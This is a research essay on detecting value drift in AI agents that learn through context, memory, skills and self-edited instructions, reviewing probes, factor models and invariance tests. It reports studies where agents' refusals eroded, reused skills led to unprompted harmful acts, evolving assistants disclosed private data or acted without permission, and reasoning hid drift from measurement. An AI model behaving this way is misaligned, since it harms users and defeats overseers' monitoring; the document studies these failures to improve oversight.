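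Lampinen and colleagues think the model's internal activity adapts to the role it is playing, and prefer this explanation to a change in its beliefs. The model's answers also changed, with its accuracy on questions about spiritual energy falling from 78 per cent to zero after the conversation about that topic. The probe had therefore reacted to a real change in the model, even though the facts, which its name suggests it measures, had not changed.

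The experiments covered few conversations and reversed the ethics probe only with the opposite-day prompt. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, showed little change. The experiments changed only the conversation, not a memory store or the weights. Stored notes reach a model through its context, so they could have similar effects, but these experiments don't establish this.

*STONIC* found that probes can also fail when the scenarios change. Probes trained on one collection of scenarios transferred well to the others when predicting a model's ratings, but did worse than a baseline with shuffled labels when predicting choices between two replies.

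A probe that never changes faces the same problem as a questionnaire that never changes. Suppose the agent's activations on occasion t are the sum of an average level μ, a direction u multiplied by the importance of caring η, and everything else, ε. The probe's score is then

$$s_t = (w \cdot \mu_t + b) + (w \cdot u_t)\,\eta_t + w \cdot \varepsilon_t.$$

This is the factor model again, where the first term is the intercept, w · u is the loading and the last term is the residual. The researcher controls w and b, but the intercept and the loading also depend on μ and u, which are properties of the agent and can change as it changes.

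In the following invented example, the model has two activations. The probe's weights are 1 and 0, and b and the residual are zero.

| What changed | Average activations | Direction for caring | Importance of caring | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (at release) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| The importance of caring | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 5 |
| The average activations | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
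| The direction turns by 60 degrees | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 3.5 |
| The direction reverses | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

A score of 5 can mean that caring has become more important or that the agent's average activity has shifted. If the direction reverses, a rise in caring lowers the score.

Researchers also use such directions to change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running, a method called steering. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. This complicates testing a questionnaire by steering a copy of an agent to be more caring, because an intervention that works at release may do nothing in month six, or make the copy less caring.

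Training a new probe at every checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because the scores no longer have a common zero or unit, just as they wouldn't if each date had its own questionnaire. The researcher also needs correctly labelled examples. Sentences labelled as caring or uncaring are easy to find, but a probe trained on them may only detect that a text is about caring, including when the agent is reading about somebody else's kindness.

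Lampinen and colleagues could tell that their factuality probe had reversed because facts, such as that sound can't travel through a vacuum, don't change with what the model has been talking about. Nobody has a similar list of correct answers for how much an agent cares about its colleagues. If a caring probe reversed between release and month six, we couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the agent's values or the meaning of the probe's direction had changed.

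## Experiments that add context, memory or skills and measure again

Since late 2025, several teams have measured a model before and after adding debates, long work sessions, stored memories, new skills or edits to the model's own instructions. They mostly measured things closely related to values (moral judgements, reasons, refusals and choices of tool settings) rather than using value questionnaires. None of the teams fitted a factor model to the answers from before and after to test whether its loadings and intercepts had stayed the same. Any conclusions about values from these experiments therefore depend on their comparison conditions.

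### Added context

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model for its position on a question, gave it a task, and asked again while the text from the task was still in its context. In one task, two models from different developers spent ten rounds debating a moral dilemma, or a request that one of them would accept and the other refuse. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors and then answered survey questions about politics. The researchers also recorded actions by giving the model tools and a job in which each choice implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant would. A second model judged which position each choice implied.

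The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

| Model | Stated, after debate | In action, after debate | Stated, after reading | In action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that actions broadly follow stated positions, but only loosely. Claude's actions changed more often than its statements. When one model tried to persuade the other, statements changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. The choice of persuasion technique affected statements but had no detectable effect on actions, which is odd if both reflect the same underlying value.

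Some of the change may be chance, because the main comparison has no arm in which a model answers twice with nothing in between. In a second version of the questions, with answers from 0 to 100, the scoring itself can produce an apparent shift. The researchers counted a change as positive when it moved away from the model's first answer, towards the other side of 50. If a model has no opinion and its answers scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 20, its first answer will be about 16 points from 50 on average, and its second will average 50. This would appear as a shift of 16 points, although nothing has changed. This is an extreme case, and GPT-5's shift of 29 points after debate is well above it, but DeepSeek V3.1's shift of 18 is only slightly above it and GPT-OSS-120B's shift of 13 is below it.

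A debate also gives the model more information about the question. Ten rounds on a dilemma bring up consequences and exceptions that the bare question left out, so the model may be applying the same values to a more specific case. Geng and colleagues checked part of this in the reading task by blanking out the sentences most closely related to each question. On a subset of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 per cent of cases, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences blanked out. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent. The overall tone of a text was therefore enough to change Grok 4's position. Tone could affect a model's values, but it could equally affect whose point of view the model expresses.

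The experiment closest to a repeated questionnaire measured personality. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave a ten-item Big Five test to identical copies of a Qwen model before and after 30 rounds of conversation. The copies talked in pairs about how to divide a public budget, and a memory store carried notes from one round to the next. Each copy also had a private brief that framed the problem in a certain way. Some other groups got the brief but had no conversation, while others spent the 30 rounds writing alone.

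For each copy, the researchers added up the absolute changes in its five trait scores. The table shows the differences between conditions in two scenarios, one about community grants and one about helping workers through automation.

| Comparison | Grants | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and conversation, minus brief only | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Brief and solitary writing, minus brief only | 0.69 | 0.71 |
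| Conversation minus solitary writing | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Brief only, minus neither | −0.43 | −0.27 |

A difference of 0.92 over five traits averages about 0.18 scale points per trait. The effect of conversation was statistically significant in both scenarios (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039), but about three quarters of the effect also appeared when the copies wrote alone, and the remaining difference was not significant. The effect seems to depend more on accumulating text of any kind than on having a partner.

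Chance always adds to absolute changes. If a trait score moves up by 0.2 in one copy and down by 0.2 in another, the average change is zero but the average absolute change is 0.2. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the saved copies at temperature 0. Copies with only the brief gave exactly the same answers before and after, and the effect of conversation was still 1.23 and 1.09.

The direction of change depended on the topic. Extraversion and neuroticism rose by 0.34 and 0.40 in the grants scenario, while agreeableness and openness fell by 0.23 and 0.31 in the automation scenario. Half of the test's items are reverse-keyed, one for each trait, so a general increase in agreement can't explain these changes, but a new reading of the items or more flattering answers could. With only two items per trait, a factor model could hardly have shown whether the traits themselves had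 changed.

Zheng and colleagues treat each run as one observation because the eight copies in it share a history. Counting eight runs as 64 independent agents would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Long work sessions

Evolving agents accumulate context mostly from work, and real work sessions are much longer than these debates. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions in which people had used coding agents. They copied the conversation at various points, asked a few unrelated questions in the copy, and then discarded it, so the questions could not affect the session itself. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and layout.

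Ding and colleagues tested 23 models after a real session of 9,643 agent steps and after filler. When asked about its favourite programming language, a Claude model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after hours of debugging. A judge model rated such replies from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). For 17 of the models, scores after the session and after the filler differed by at least 0.30 points. Results varied a lot between models, and one scored slightly more like an assistant after the real session.

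Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Many coding agents summarise a long conversation when it no longer fits in the context, and 169 such summaries changed the score by only −0.03 on average. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect to the real history. If researchers measure an agent at release, with an empty context, and again in month six, the whole difference might therefore have appeared on the first day.

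The size of the shift depends on the judge. With the main judge, the average over all sessions was 0.165 points. Five judges from different model families gave estimates that differed even in sign, and their combined estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. Simple counts of hedging phrases and other text features also showed a change, so the shift is not purely a product of the judge, but its size remains uncertain. The shift also varied among newer models in an extension from September 2026. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

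Ding and colleagues say they measure a manner of speaking and make no claim about a hidden personality. That caution is right, because a model that names Python may have been inclined towards Python all along and only stopped adding a disclaimer. In a value questionnaire, dropping disclaimers would probably change the intercepts.

Inserting a short reminder once restored the usual replies in nearly all the models. The reminder stated that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer the judge rewards, so the recovery may not show that nothing deep had changed. On tasks with a strict output format, a similarly structured reminder that did not mention the model's identity worked just as well.

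Researchers had tested models' values in different contexts before these experiments. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-40 to 21 models, all now long outdated, after short chats about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess. Mixtral 8x7B, the most stable model, ranked its values similarly after different topics, with an average correlation of 0.84. The average was only 0.17 for a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

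Kovač and colleagues also told models to play fictional characters and checked whether the characters kept their order on each value, for instance whether one always scored higher on tradition than another. For Mixtral, the correlation between topics was 0.42 after 3 messages and 0.15 after 43. The correlation could fall this much without any change in the characters' order if they became more alike. If their stable levels have a variance of 0.42 and the noise has a variance of 0.58, the reliability formula gives a correlation of 0.42. If the first variance shrinks to 0.10 and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.15. The study did find that the characters drifted towards a similar profile, presumably that of the ordinary assistant.

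Questionnaire scores were only weakly related to behaviour. Characters with higher benevolence scores gave more coins to a beggar, but the correlation was below 0.3 even in the best model.

### Telling drift from noise

A change in score means little unless we know how much scores vary without any intervention. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adapts four checks that laboratories use to test weighing scales.

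- Measure the same model twice. The difference should be zero apart from noise.
- Cause drift of known strength and see whether the instrument detects it.
- Work out how much of the noise comes from the model and how much from the judge.
- When the instrument finds no change, state how large a change it could have missed.

Kaplan caused drift by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice that contained a growing share of subtly harmful answers. The test questions covered other topics, such as whether the model would take resources it did not need or accept being shut down. The instrument could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

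Suppose that on each date a researcher asks the office agent 30 questions about caring, and the change per question has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard error of the average change is 0.6/√30, or about 0.11. An average change of about 0.21 points is then significant at the 5 per cent level, and the researcher has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change of about 0.31. This study could therefore find no significant change even if the agent had drifted by a quarter of a point. With 120 questions, the standard error and both of these thresholds halve. Asking six paraphrases of each of the 30 questions helps less than asking 180 separate questions, because answers to paraphrases resemble each other. Kaplan therefore counts each question once, however many paraphrases it has.

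Repeating identical questions also underestimates the noise. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three model services ran the same tasks repeatedly at temperature 0, and between 0.7 and 2.7 per cent of the results ever changed. Altering the wording caused more variation than rerunning did. These tasks involved calling tools and had nothing to do with values, but a value score might likewise be almost perfectly repeatable with one set of sentences and still differ noticeably with another.

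Kaplan's most surprising result is that Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two models, hardly changed its answers until 90 per cent of the medical advice in its training was harmful, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Many operators treat this setting as a matter of cost. Readings of the model's internal activity also moved steadily, in agreement with the answers it gave without reasoning, although such readings can lose their meaning as a model changes.

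In factor-model terms, reasoning had brought the loading close to zero, so the answers stayed the same even though the disposition had changed. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning also hid some of the drift, perhaps half as much as real reasoning did. If an operator shortened the office agent's reasoning between release and month six to save money, its scores could change even if its weights and memory stayed the same. If the reasoning stayed on, a real change might not show up in the scores at all.

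### Added memory

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most careful study of memory, builds several of these checks into its design. It examined the reasons a model gives for its advice, using 422 questions that have no single right answer but whose answers should not depend on who is asking. A labelling model assigned each step of the reasoning to a category of values (social, practical, protective or personal), with 11 subcategories. The study then compared the sequence of categories with and without a stored fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability.

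One of the two distance measures aligns the sequences in order and counts the mismatches. Suppose the model's advice on a workplace dispute follows the sequence "protective, practical, social" without memory and "personal, practical, social" with memory. One of the three steps differs, so the distance is 0.33.

Three comparisons make the distances interpretable. Repeating a question without any memory gives the noise floor, the distance that arises by chance. The negative control adds filler words, spaces or punctuation, and should leave the distance at that level. The positive control adds information about a major event in the user's life, such as a bereavement or a serious illness, and should increase the distance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the negative control raised the distance by 11 per cent, which was not significant, and the positive control raised it by 78 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, the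 increases were 2 and 23 per cent.

Ordinary facts about the user had an effect between those of the two controls. They shifted the reasoning by clearly more than the noise floor in all four models, by 0.77 to 0.90 standard deviations in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 0.35 to 0.49 in GPT-OSS-120B. The final advice often still looked sensible.

These results show that memory changes the reasons a model gives, but not that it changes the model's values. The stored facts describe the user, and an adviser with fixed values may well choose different reasons for different people. Fang and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation by selecting questions where the user's attributes are irrelevant, but a model might still read a question differently when it comes from someone who is seriously ill. A distance also has no direction, so it doesn't show which values gained weight.

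In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how agents act when a memory is unrelated to the task. In one scenario, an agent merging a large product catalogue has a memory that the user likes to skim novels, which can lead it to choose a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one. They used fixed rules, not a judge model, to determine whether a setting had become worse. Across eight models, memories of this kind worsened 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories of similar length and detail.

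These figures are a worst case, because an automatic process had revised each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Shared vocabulary also raised the figures, since a memory that contains the word "quick" may lead a model to choose a setting called "quick". When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove such overlaps, the excess over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 in GPT-5.4.

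The neutral memories rule out the mere presence of memory as the cause, and few other experiments on agents include this control. But the agent's own priorities may not have changed. It may be trying to please the user as much as before, using notes that the user hates waiting. Two findings favour this interpretation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. Common memory software also often dropped the personal context when it stored a preference, so a remark about novels became a general instruction.

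Memory can also outlast an attempt to undo a change. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced an agent's careful self-description with one that called for short, decisive answers. The agent next dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it stored some of these experiences. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memory. A judge model scored how decisive the agent was on five workplace problems, such as a suspicious payment.

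| Self-description | Stored memory | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Kept | 5.4 |

Restoring the text removed 1.6 of the 5 points, so 68 per cent of the shift remained. Tallam regards the experiment as a small proof of concept. It also lacks a control condition in which an agent keeps its careful self-description throughout and meets the same impatient users. If that agent also scored 5.4, the users' preferences alone would explain the remaining shift, and the temporary change of self-description would have had no lasting effect.

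The agent's notes overrode a self-description that called for caution. The trait, a tendency to be concise and leave out caveats, is close to what the advice to stop hedging would produce in the office agent.

Studies of memory also need a baseline measurement of values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, simulated about 1,200 people with profiles from the World Values Survey. The simulated people discussed topics such as the retirement age, and a summary of each conversation was added to their memory. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2 to 7 per cent drifted substantially later. Measuring values only at the end and comparing them with the assigned profiles would have made the initial failures look like drift.

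Memories of an agent's own work can affect whether it refuses harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. The agent's refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 per cent without these strategies in its context to 54.4 per cent with them, although its weights had not changed.

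Advice on finishing software tasks might make the model care less about harm, or it might lead the model to read a harmful request as another programming problem. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it has no condition with neutral text of the same length.

The same researchers found that when a model retrained itself on its own exercises, its safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In the long coding sessions, by contrast, the shift was present from the start. Changes in weights may well accumulate where changes in context do not, though the two experiments measured very different things. The researchers also tested a customer-service agent every ten rounds for 100 rounds, using only ten test questions each time. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 50 per cent, ten questions give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so individual rises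 and falls in the results are weak evidence of real change.

### Added skills

A skill library is easier to isolate than a conversation because researchers can delete everything else. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, testing 21 combinations of four agents and six skill-learning methods. Each agent went through 18 tasks, half of them harmful and half ordinary, and saved procedures that had worked. The researchers wiped the conversation and files after every task and kept only the library. Then they gave the agent three ordinary tasks in a new session.

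All 21 combinations saved at least some unsafe procedures, and 15 acted harmfully in the new session without being asked to. The same agents had been safe on those tasks without a library. Only the library carried over to the new session, so it must have caused the difference.

The agents' behaviour became worse, but it would be misleading to say that they had acquired worse values. All four used the same underlying model with fixed weights, and an agent that follows a saved procedure may not notice what one of the steps does. Mao and colleagues also removed the unsafe steps from skills while checking that the skills still worked. Harm in the new session fell by 16 percentage points, and the agent's useful work stayed within 1.3 points of its previous level. Most of the harm thus came from particular passages in the skill files.

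*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs every evolving agent with a copy that does not evolve. Its 48 task sequences simulate a personal assistant with access to email, calendars, and financial and health records. In the first part of each sequence, the evolving agent may revise its instructions, memory procedures or skills, depending on the sequence. The researchers then disable these revisions and test both agents on later tasks. The harms they measure include disclosing more private information than a task requires and acting without permission.

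The evolving agents completed more of the later tasks than the non-evolving agents in all but one combination of model and type of change. They also had safety failures that the non-evolving agents did not have, partly because the researchers kept only safety tests that the non-evolving agent had completed safely. The researchers then searched for versions of those tests on which the evolving agent failed. This method can prove that such failures exist, but the failure rates don't indicate how common they are in ordinary use.

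### When ability changes and values do not

Rising completion rates confound every behavioural measure of values. Suppose a colleague asks an office agent to correct a mistake in her pay. At release, the agent wants to help but can't use the payroll system, so it expresses sympathy and gives her a number to call. By month six it has a payroll skill and corrects the mistake itself. Someone who scores caring by how often the agent solves colleagues' problems will see a large increase, even though the agent held the same value all along and has only become able to act on it.

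If willingness and ability are independent, the probability that the agent helps is the product of the two. The numbers are invented.

| | Willing | Able | Helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Month six, same values | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Month six, cares less | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the rate of helping doubles with no change in values. In the third row, the agent cares less than it did at release but helps more often. Ability works like a factor loading because it determines how strongly willingness shows in behaviour, so metric invariance fails when ability changes.

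The confound applies to harm as well. An assistant that has learned to combine a calendar entry with an insurance record can disclose things that a less skilled one would never have found. Das and colleagues made sure that each task could be completed safely, so the evolved agent had an alternative, but we can't tell whether the non-evolving agent would have chosen it if it had had the same ability. This is more likely to matter because the researchers favoured learning tasks that the non-evolving agent failed at first. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with skill learning raising performance on ordinary tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and success at harmful tasks in 17.

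This problem affects refusals less, because declining a request takes little skill. In the coding experiment by Shao and colleagues, refusals fell by 45 percentage points, while successful harmful completions rose by only 20 points, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. By subtraction, the agent neither refused nor succeeded on a quarter of the requests. A researcher who counted only successes would have seen less than half of the change in willingness. If the agent later became a better programmer, successes could rise again even if it refused just as often.

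### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents can edit the instructions about what they should value. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and let them rewrite it. A model could draft a new version, test it in conversations, adopt it and start again, or declare itself finished. In each of the 54 runs, the model was asked to pursue its own improvement or its own happiness, or was given no particular goal. Two Claude models stopped on their own in every run. GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs, and one GPT-4o run reached version 101 of the prompt.

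Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the revisions, while much of the vocabulary around them changed. Stroganov points out that the study measures what the prompts contain, not what the models do, so this persistence doesn't show that the models' values were stable. The study also tracks values across versions by searching for word stems, so "honesty" counts as stable even if its meaning has shifted from admitting mistakes to speaking bluntly. The measure can't detect such a response shift.

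The opposite error is also possible. Another part of the analysis counts a value only if the prompt presents it as good. The Claude models mentioned safety mainly as a rule to follow, so the analysis didn't count it as one of their values. If an agent replaced "I care about people's safety" with a list of things it must never do, its safety score would fall, even though it might behave more safely.

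Self-revision can also weaken the effect of the original value statement. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents with different value statements worked repeatedly on programming problems. In some runs the statement stayed fixed, and in others the agent could revise it at each step. The range of average final scores across values was three times as wide with fixed statements as with revisable ones. Agents that started with openness did worse when they could revise their statements, and those that started with conservation did better.

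The convergence might mean that the agents came to hold similar values, or that the statements came to matter less. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements were longer and more specific to the task than the originals. A general value may have become advice on one kind of program, and a score based on the statement's wording would then measure different things at the start and at the end.

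## How a single evolving agent could be tested

The factor models behind the invariance tests need answers that vary together, and a single checkpoint of a single agent supplies hardly any. Suppose a researcher puts each item to a fresh copy of the office agent, so that no answer can influence another. The covariance between the answers to items i and j then has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = E\big[\text{Cov}(x_i, x_j \mid z)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(E[x_i \mid z],\; E[x_j \mid z]\big),$$

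where z is the agent's internal state. The first part is the average covariance within a state, which is zero here because the copies answer independently. The second part is the covariance of the expected answers across states. With only one state the expected answers don't vary, so this part is zero too. After a thousand answers to each item, the sample correlations would scatter around zero with a standard error of about 0.03. Caring could be the agent's highest priority, and a factor analysis would still find no caring factor.

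If the agent answers all 57 items in one conversation, correlations do appear, because its earlier answers are in the context for later items. An agent that gives a 5 by chance on the first caring item may choose 5 on the next one to be consistent. A factor extracted from such data would describe how chance answers influence later ones.

### What counts as a respondent

A researcher therefore has to get variation from somewhere else, and the source determines what a factor means.

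| Source of variation | What differs between respondents | What a factor would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one state | Random draws, and earlier answers in the same run | How chance answers carry over to later ones |
| Copies with different histories | Memory, skills or weights | A dimension along which experience changes this agent |
| One state in varied contexts | The text that precedes the question | How far a situation or role changes the answers |
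| Different models | Developers' training | A lasting difference between products |

Comparing copies of an agent that have different histories is the closest test of drift, because experience causes the differences between the copies, as it would cause drift. Varying the context is easier to set up but more likely to mislead, because a clear structure across contexts, like the circle that value anchoring produced, may reflect only the agent's knowledge of what the values mean. A factor found across different models may not exist among copies of one agent.

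The number of respondents is easy to overstate. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance, because treating dependent answers as independent inflates significance. If 300 copies answer ten times each, there are 300 respondents, not 3,000. Lin regards measurement invariance as not applicable to studies of a single model, but says that comparisons of model versions may need it. For this purpose, each checkpoint of an evolving agent is a new version, even if the agent's name stays the same.

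### One agent over time and many agents at once

A factor structure that fits many agents well may not describe how one of them changes. The psychologist Raymond Cattell pictured data as a box whose sides are persons, variables and occasions. Ordinary factor analysis (R-technique) uses a slice of the box with many persons on one occasion, while single-person factor analysis (P-technique) uses one person on many occasions.

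Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates his 2004 argument that results from comparing people at one time need not hold for one person over time, or vice versa. They carry over only if the process is ergodic. For normally distributed data, this means that the process must be stationary, with constant means, variances and dependencies over time, and that every person must follow the same model. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary diary study in which everybody feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious on average. A survey on one evening would find a positive correlation between drinking and anxiety, even though the relationship is negative within each person.

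The evidence is less settled on how much the two slices differ in practice. *Applying P-Technique Factor Analysis to Explore Person-Specific Models of Readiness-to-Exercise* found that individuals' structures differed from the structure across people. But *Differences in the Between‐Person and Within‐Person Structures of Affect*, in which 101 adults rated their mood in 100 daily sessions, describes the differences as a matter of degree. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* found that five factors fitted well both between and within persons in samples totalling 1,041 people. This last result is limited because a multilevel analysis of this kind usually estimates one within-person structure for everybody, and individuals may depart from it.

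Learning generally breaks the first condition, so an evolving agent is almost never stationary. Copies of one agent come closer than people to meeting the second condition because they start with the same weights and the same rules for updating memory. Their later histories could still lead them to read the items differently.

Fortunately, invariance requires less than ergodicity. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, separate the process that governs the latent variable from the way the items measure it. For one latent variable, their model reduces to

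$$\eta_t = \alpha + \beta\,\eta_{t-1} + \zeta_t, \qquad x_{it} = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\eta_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

The left-hand equation describes how the importance of caring changes from week to week, with α as a constant push, β as the share carried over and ζ as a random disturbance. The right-hand equation is the measurement model. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and caring starts at 0. Its expected value climbs to 0.94 after 26 weeks and levels off at 1. The process isn't stationary during the climb, so ergodicity fails. But the intercepts and loadings never change, so the scores remain comparable and the value drift would be measurable.

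### Letting the data show when the measurement changed

The usual invariance tests compare responses from dates the researcher picked. An agent might start to read "the people dear to him" differently in week 9, after a particular project, while another copy of it might do so in week 20 or never.

Latent Markov factor analysis looks for such changes without assuming when they occur. Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Markov factor analysis for exploring measurement model changes*, assume that each set of answers comes from one of a few hidden states, and that each state has its own measurement model:

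$$y_t = \nu_k + \Lambda_k f_t + e_t \quad \text{in state } k.$$

Here y is the whole set of answers on one occasion, ν the intercepts, Λ the loadings, f the factor scores and e the residuals. The probability of being in a state depends only on the state on the previous occasion. For a respondent with T occasions, the joint probability of the answers Y and the sequence of states S is

$$p(Y, S) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid s_t).$$

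The software estimates the states and their measurement models together. It uses exploratory factor analysis, so the researcher doesn't have to specify which items belong to which factor. Answers within a state are comparable because they share a measurement model. Differences between the states' models show which level of invariance has failed.

In their example, 69 young adults with anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, rated 18 emotions every evening for about three months. The analysis found three states. In the "pleasure" state, the emotions formed two factors, positive and negative. The "displeasure" state also had a separate factor for drive, which ranged from feeling determined to feeling sluggish or listless. Many participants switched between states often.

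Based on simulations, Vogelsmeier and colleagues recommend a total of 2,000 to 4,000 observations for this method, or 800 to 1,000 under favourable conditions. The method can be applied to a single respondent, but an agent measured weekly for six months would provide only 26 observations. Three hundred copies measured ten times each would provide 3,000. Sensitivity also depends on what has changed. The simulations scored recovery of the states on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average was 0.99 when two of the 20 intercepts in each state were raised by two standard deviations, but 0.47 when the states differed slightly in their loadings and had the same intercepts.

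The 2019 model fixes the average factor score at zero, which is a more serious limitation for research on drift. If caring became more important while the measurement model stayed the same, the method would register changed intercepts and might add a state. It can therefore help find when something changed, but not whether the values or the measurement changed.

Later versions would suit agents better. *Latent Markov Latent Trait Analysis for Exploring Measurement Model Changes* (Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and colleagues, 2020) replaces the factor model with an item response theory model, which can handle ordered options such as the six steps of the PVQ-RR. *Evaluating covariate effects on ESM Measurement Model changes* relates changes in the measurement model to other variables, which for an agent could be the size of its memory or the addition of a skill.

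### An illustration with 300 copies

The following design is hypothetical, but each part is feasible if the agent's state can be saved. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a similar design, in which an agent goes through long controlled interactions in a sandbox and evaluators pause its learning at regular intervals to test it.

The researcher makes 300 copies of the office agent at release. Each copy gets its own random sequence of tasks, colleagues and feedback from a common pool, covering six months of simulated work. Thirty more copies do no work. If the idle copies' scores change, experience can't be the cause, so the researcher should look for a changed setting or an unannounced update to the underlying model.

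The three checkpoints are at months one, three and six. They don't include the day of release because all 300 copies are identical then, so the factor model would have no variation to analyse. The researcher can still compare later average answers with those at release, but can't test whether the loadings have changed since then.

At each checkpoint the researcher saves every copy's state and creates temporary forks from it. Each fork answers one item and is then deleted. No working copy remembers the questionnaire, and no answer affects the next. With 57 items and ten repetitions, the study needs 513,000 short answers. The ten answers to an item are averaged to reduce random noise. (Averages are closer to a continuous scale than single answers, but a moved threshold still affects them, so it would be worth fitting a threshold model to the single answers as well.)

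A model of all 19 values at three checkpoints would have 171 variables and 14,706 variances and covariances, far too many for 300 respondents, so the researcher has to model one value at a time. For caring, three items at three checkpoints give 9 means and 45 variances and covariances.

Suppose the importance of caring rises by 0.3 between months one and six. The first item's intercept also rises by 0.2 over that period, because the agent now reads "the people dear to him" more broadly. The loadings are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the latent variance is 1, each residual variance is 0.3, and each item's residuals correlate at 0.5 between checkpoints. The table gives the expected chi-square.

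| Model | Degrees of freedom | Expected chi-square | Estimated rise in caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 15 | 15 | not comparable |
| Metric: equal loadings | 19 | 19 | not comparable |
| Scalar: equal intercepts too | 23 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Partial scalar: first item free at month six | 22 | 22 | 0.30 |
| Partial scalar with equal residual variances | 28 | 28 | 0.30 |

Constraining the loadings to be equal raises chi-square by 4 for four degrees of freedom, which is what chance would produce. Constraining the intercepts as well raises it by 31 for four more degrees of freedom, so scalar invariance fails. A researcher who ignored this would overestimate the rise in caring by a third. Freeing the one intercept that changed restores the fit and the correct estimate.

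With 300 copies, this test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 0.13 scale points in the first item's intercept. With 50 copies, the shift would have to be about 0.33.

These numbers are based on the assumption that different histories make the copies differ in caring by a standard deviation of one scale point, which may be optimistic. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the reliability of the first item falls from 0.77 to 0.23, and the loadings become hard to estimate. A pilot study should measure the standard deviation before anyone pays for half a million answers. If experience turns out to hardly affect caring, that would be a useful result, but the factor model would have little to measure.

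The copies may also fail to represent the working agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that tiny differences in state or input could grow until two trajectories have little in common. An agent could also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. All 300 copies might settle into one pattern while the working agent settles into another. Similar trajectories can't prove that there is no second attractor, however many are run, though a single different trajectory can be enough to reveal one.

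### Checks that a copy makes possible

None of these models can detect a habit that raises all three caring items in proportion to their loadings. Experiments on copies of an agent may expose such a habit, and most of these experiments would be impossible with people.

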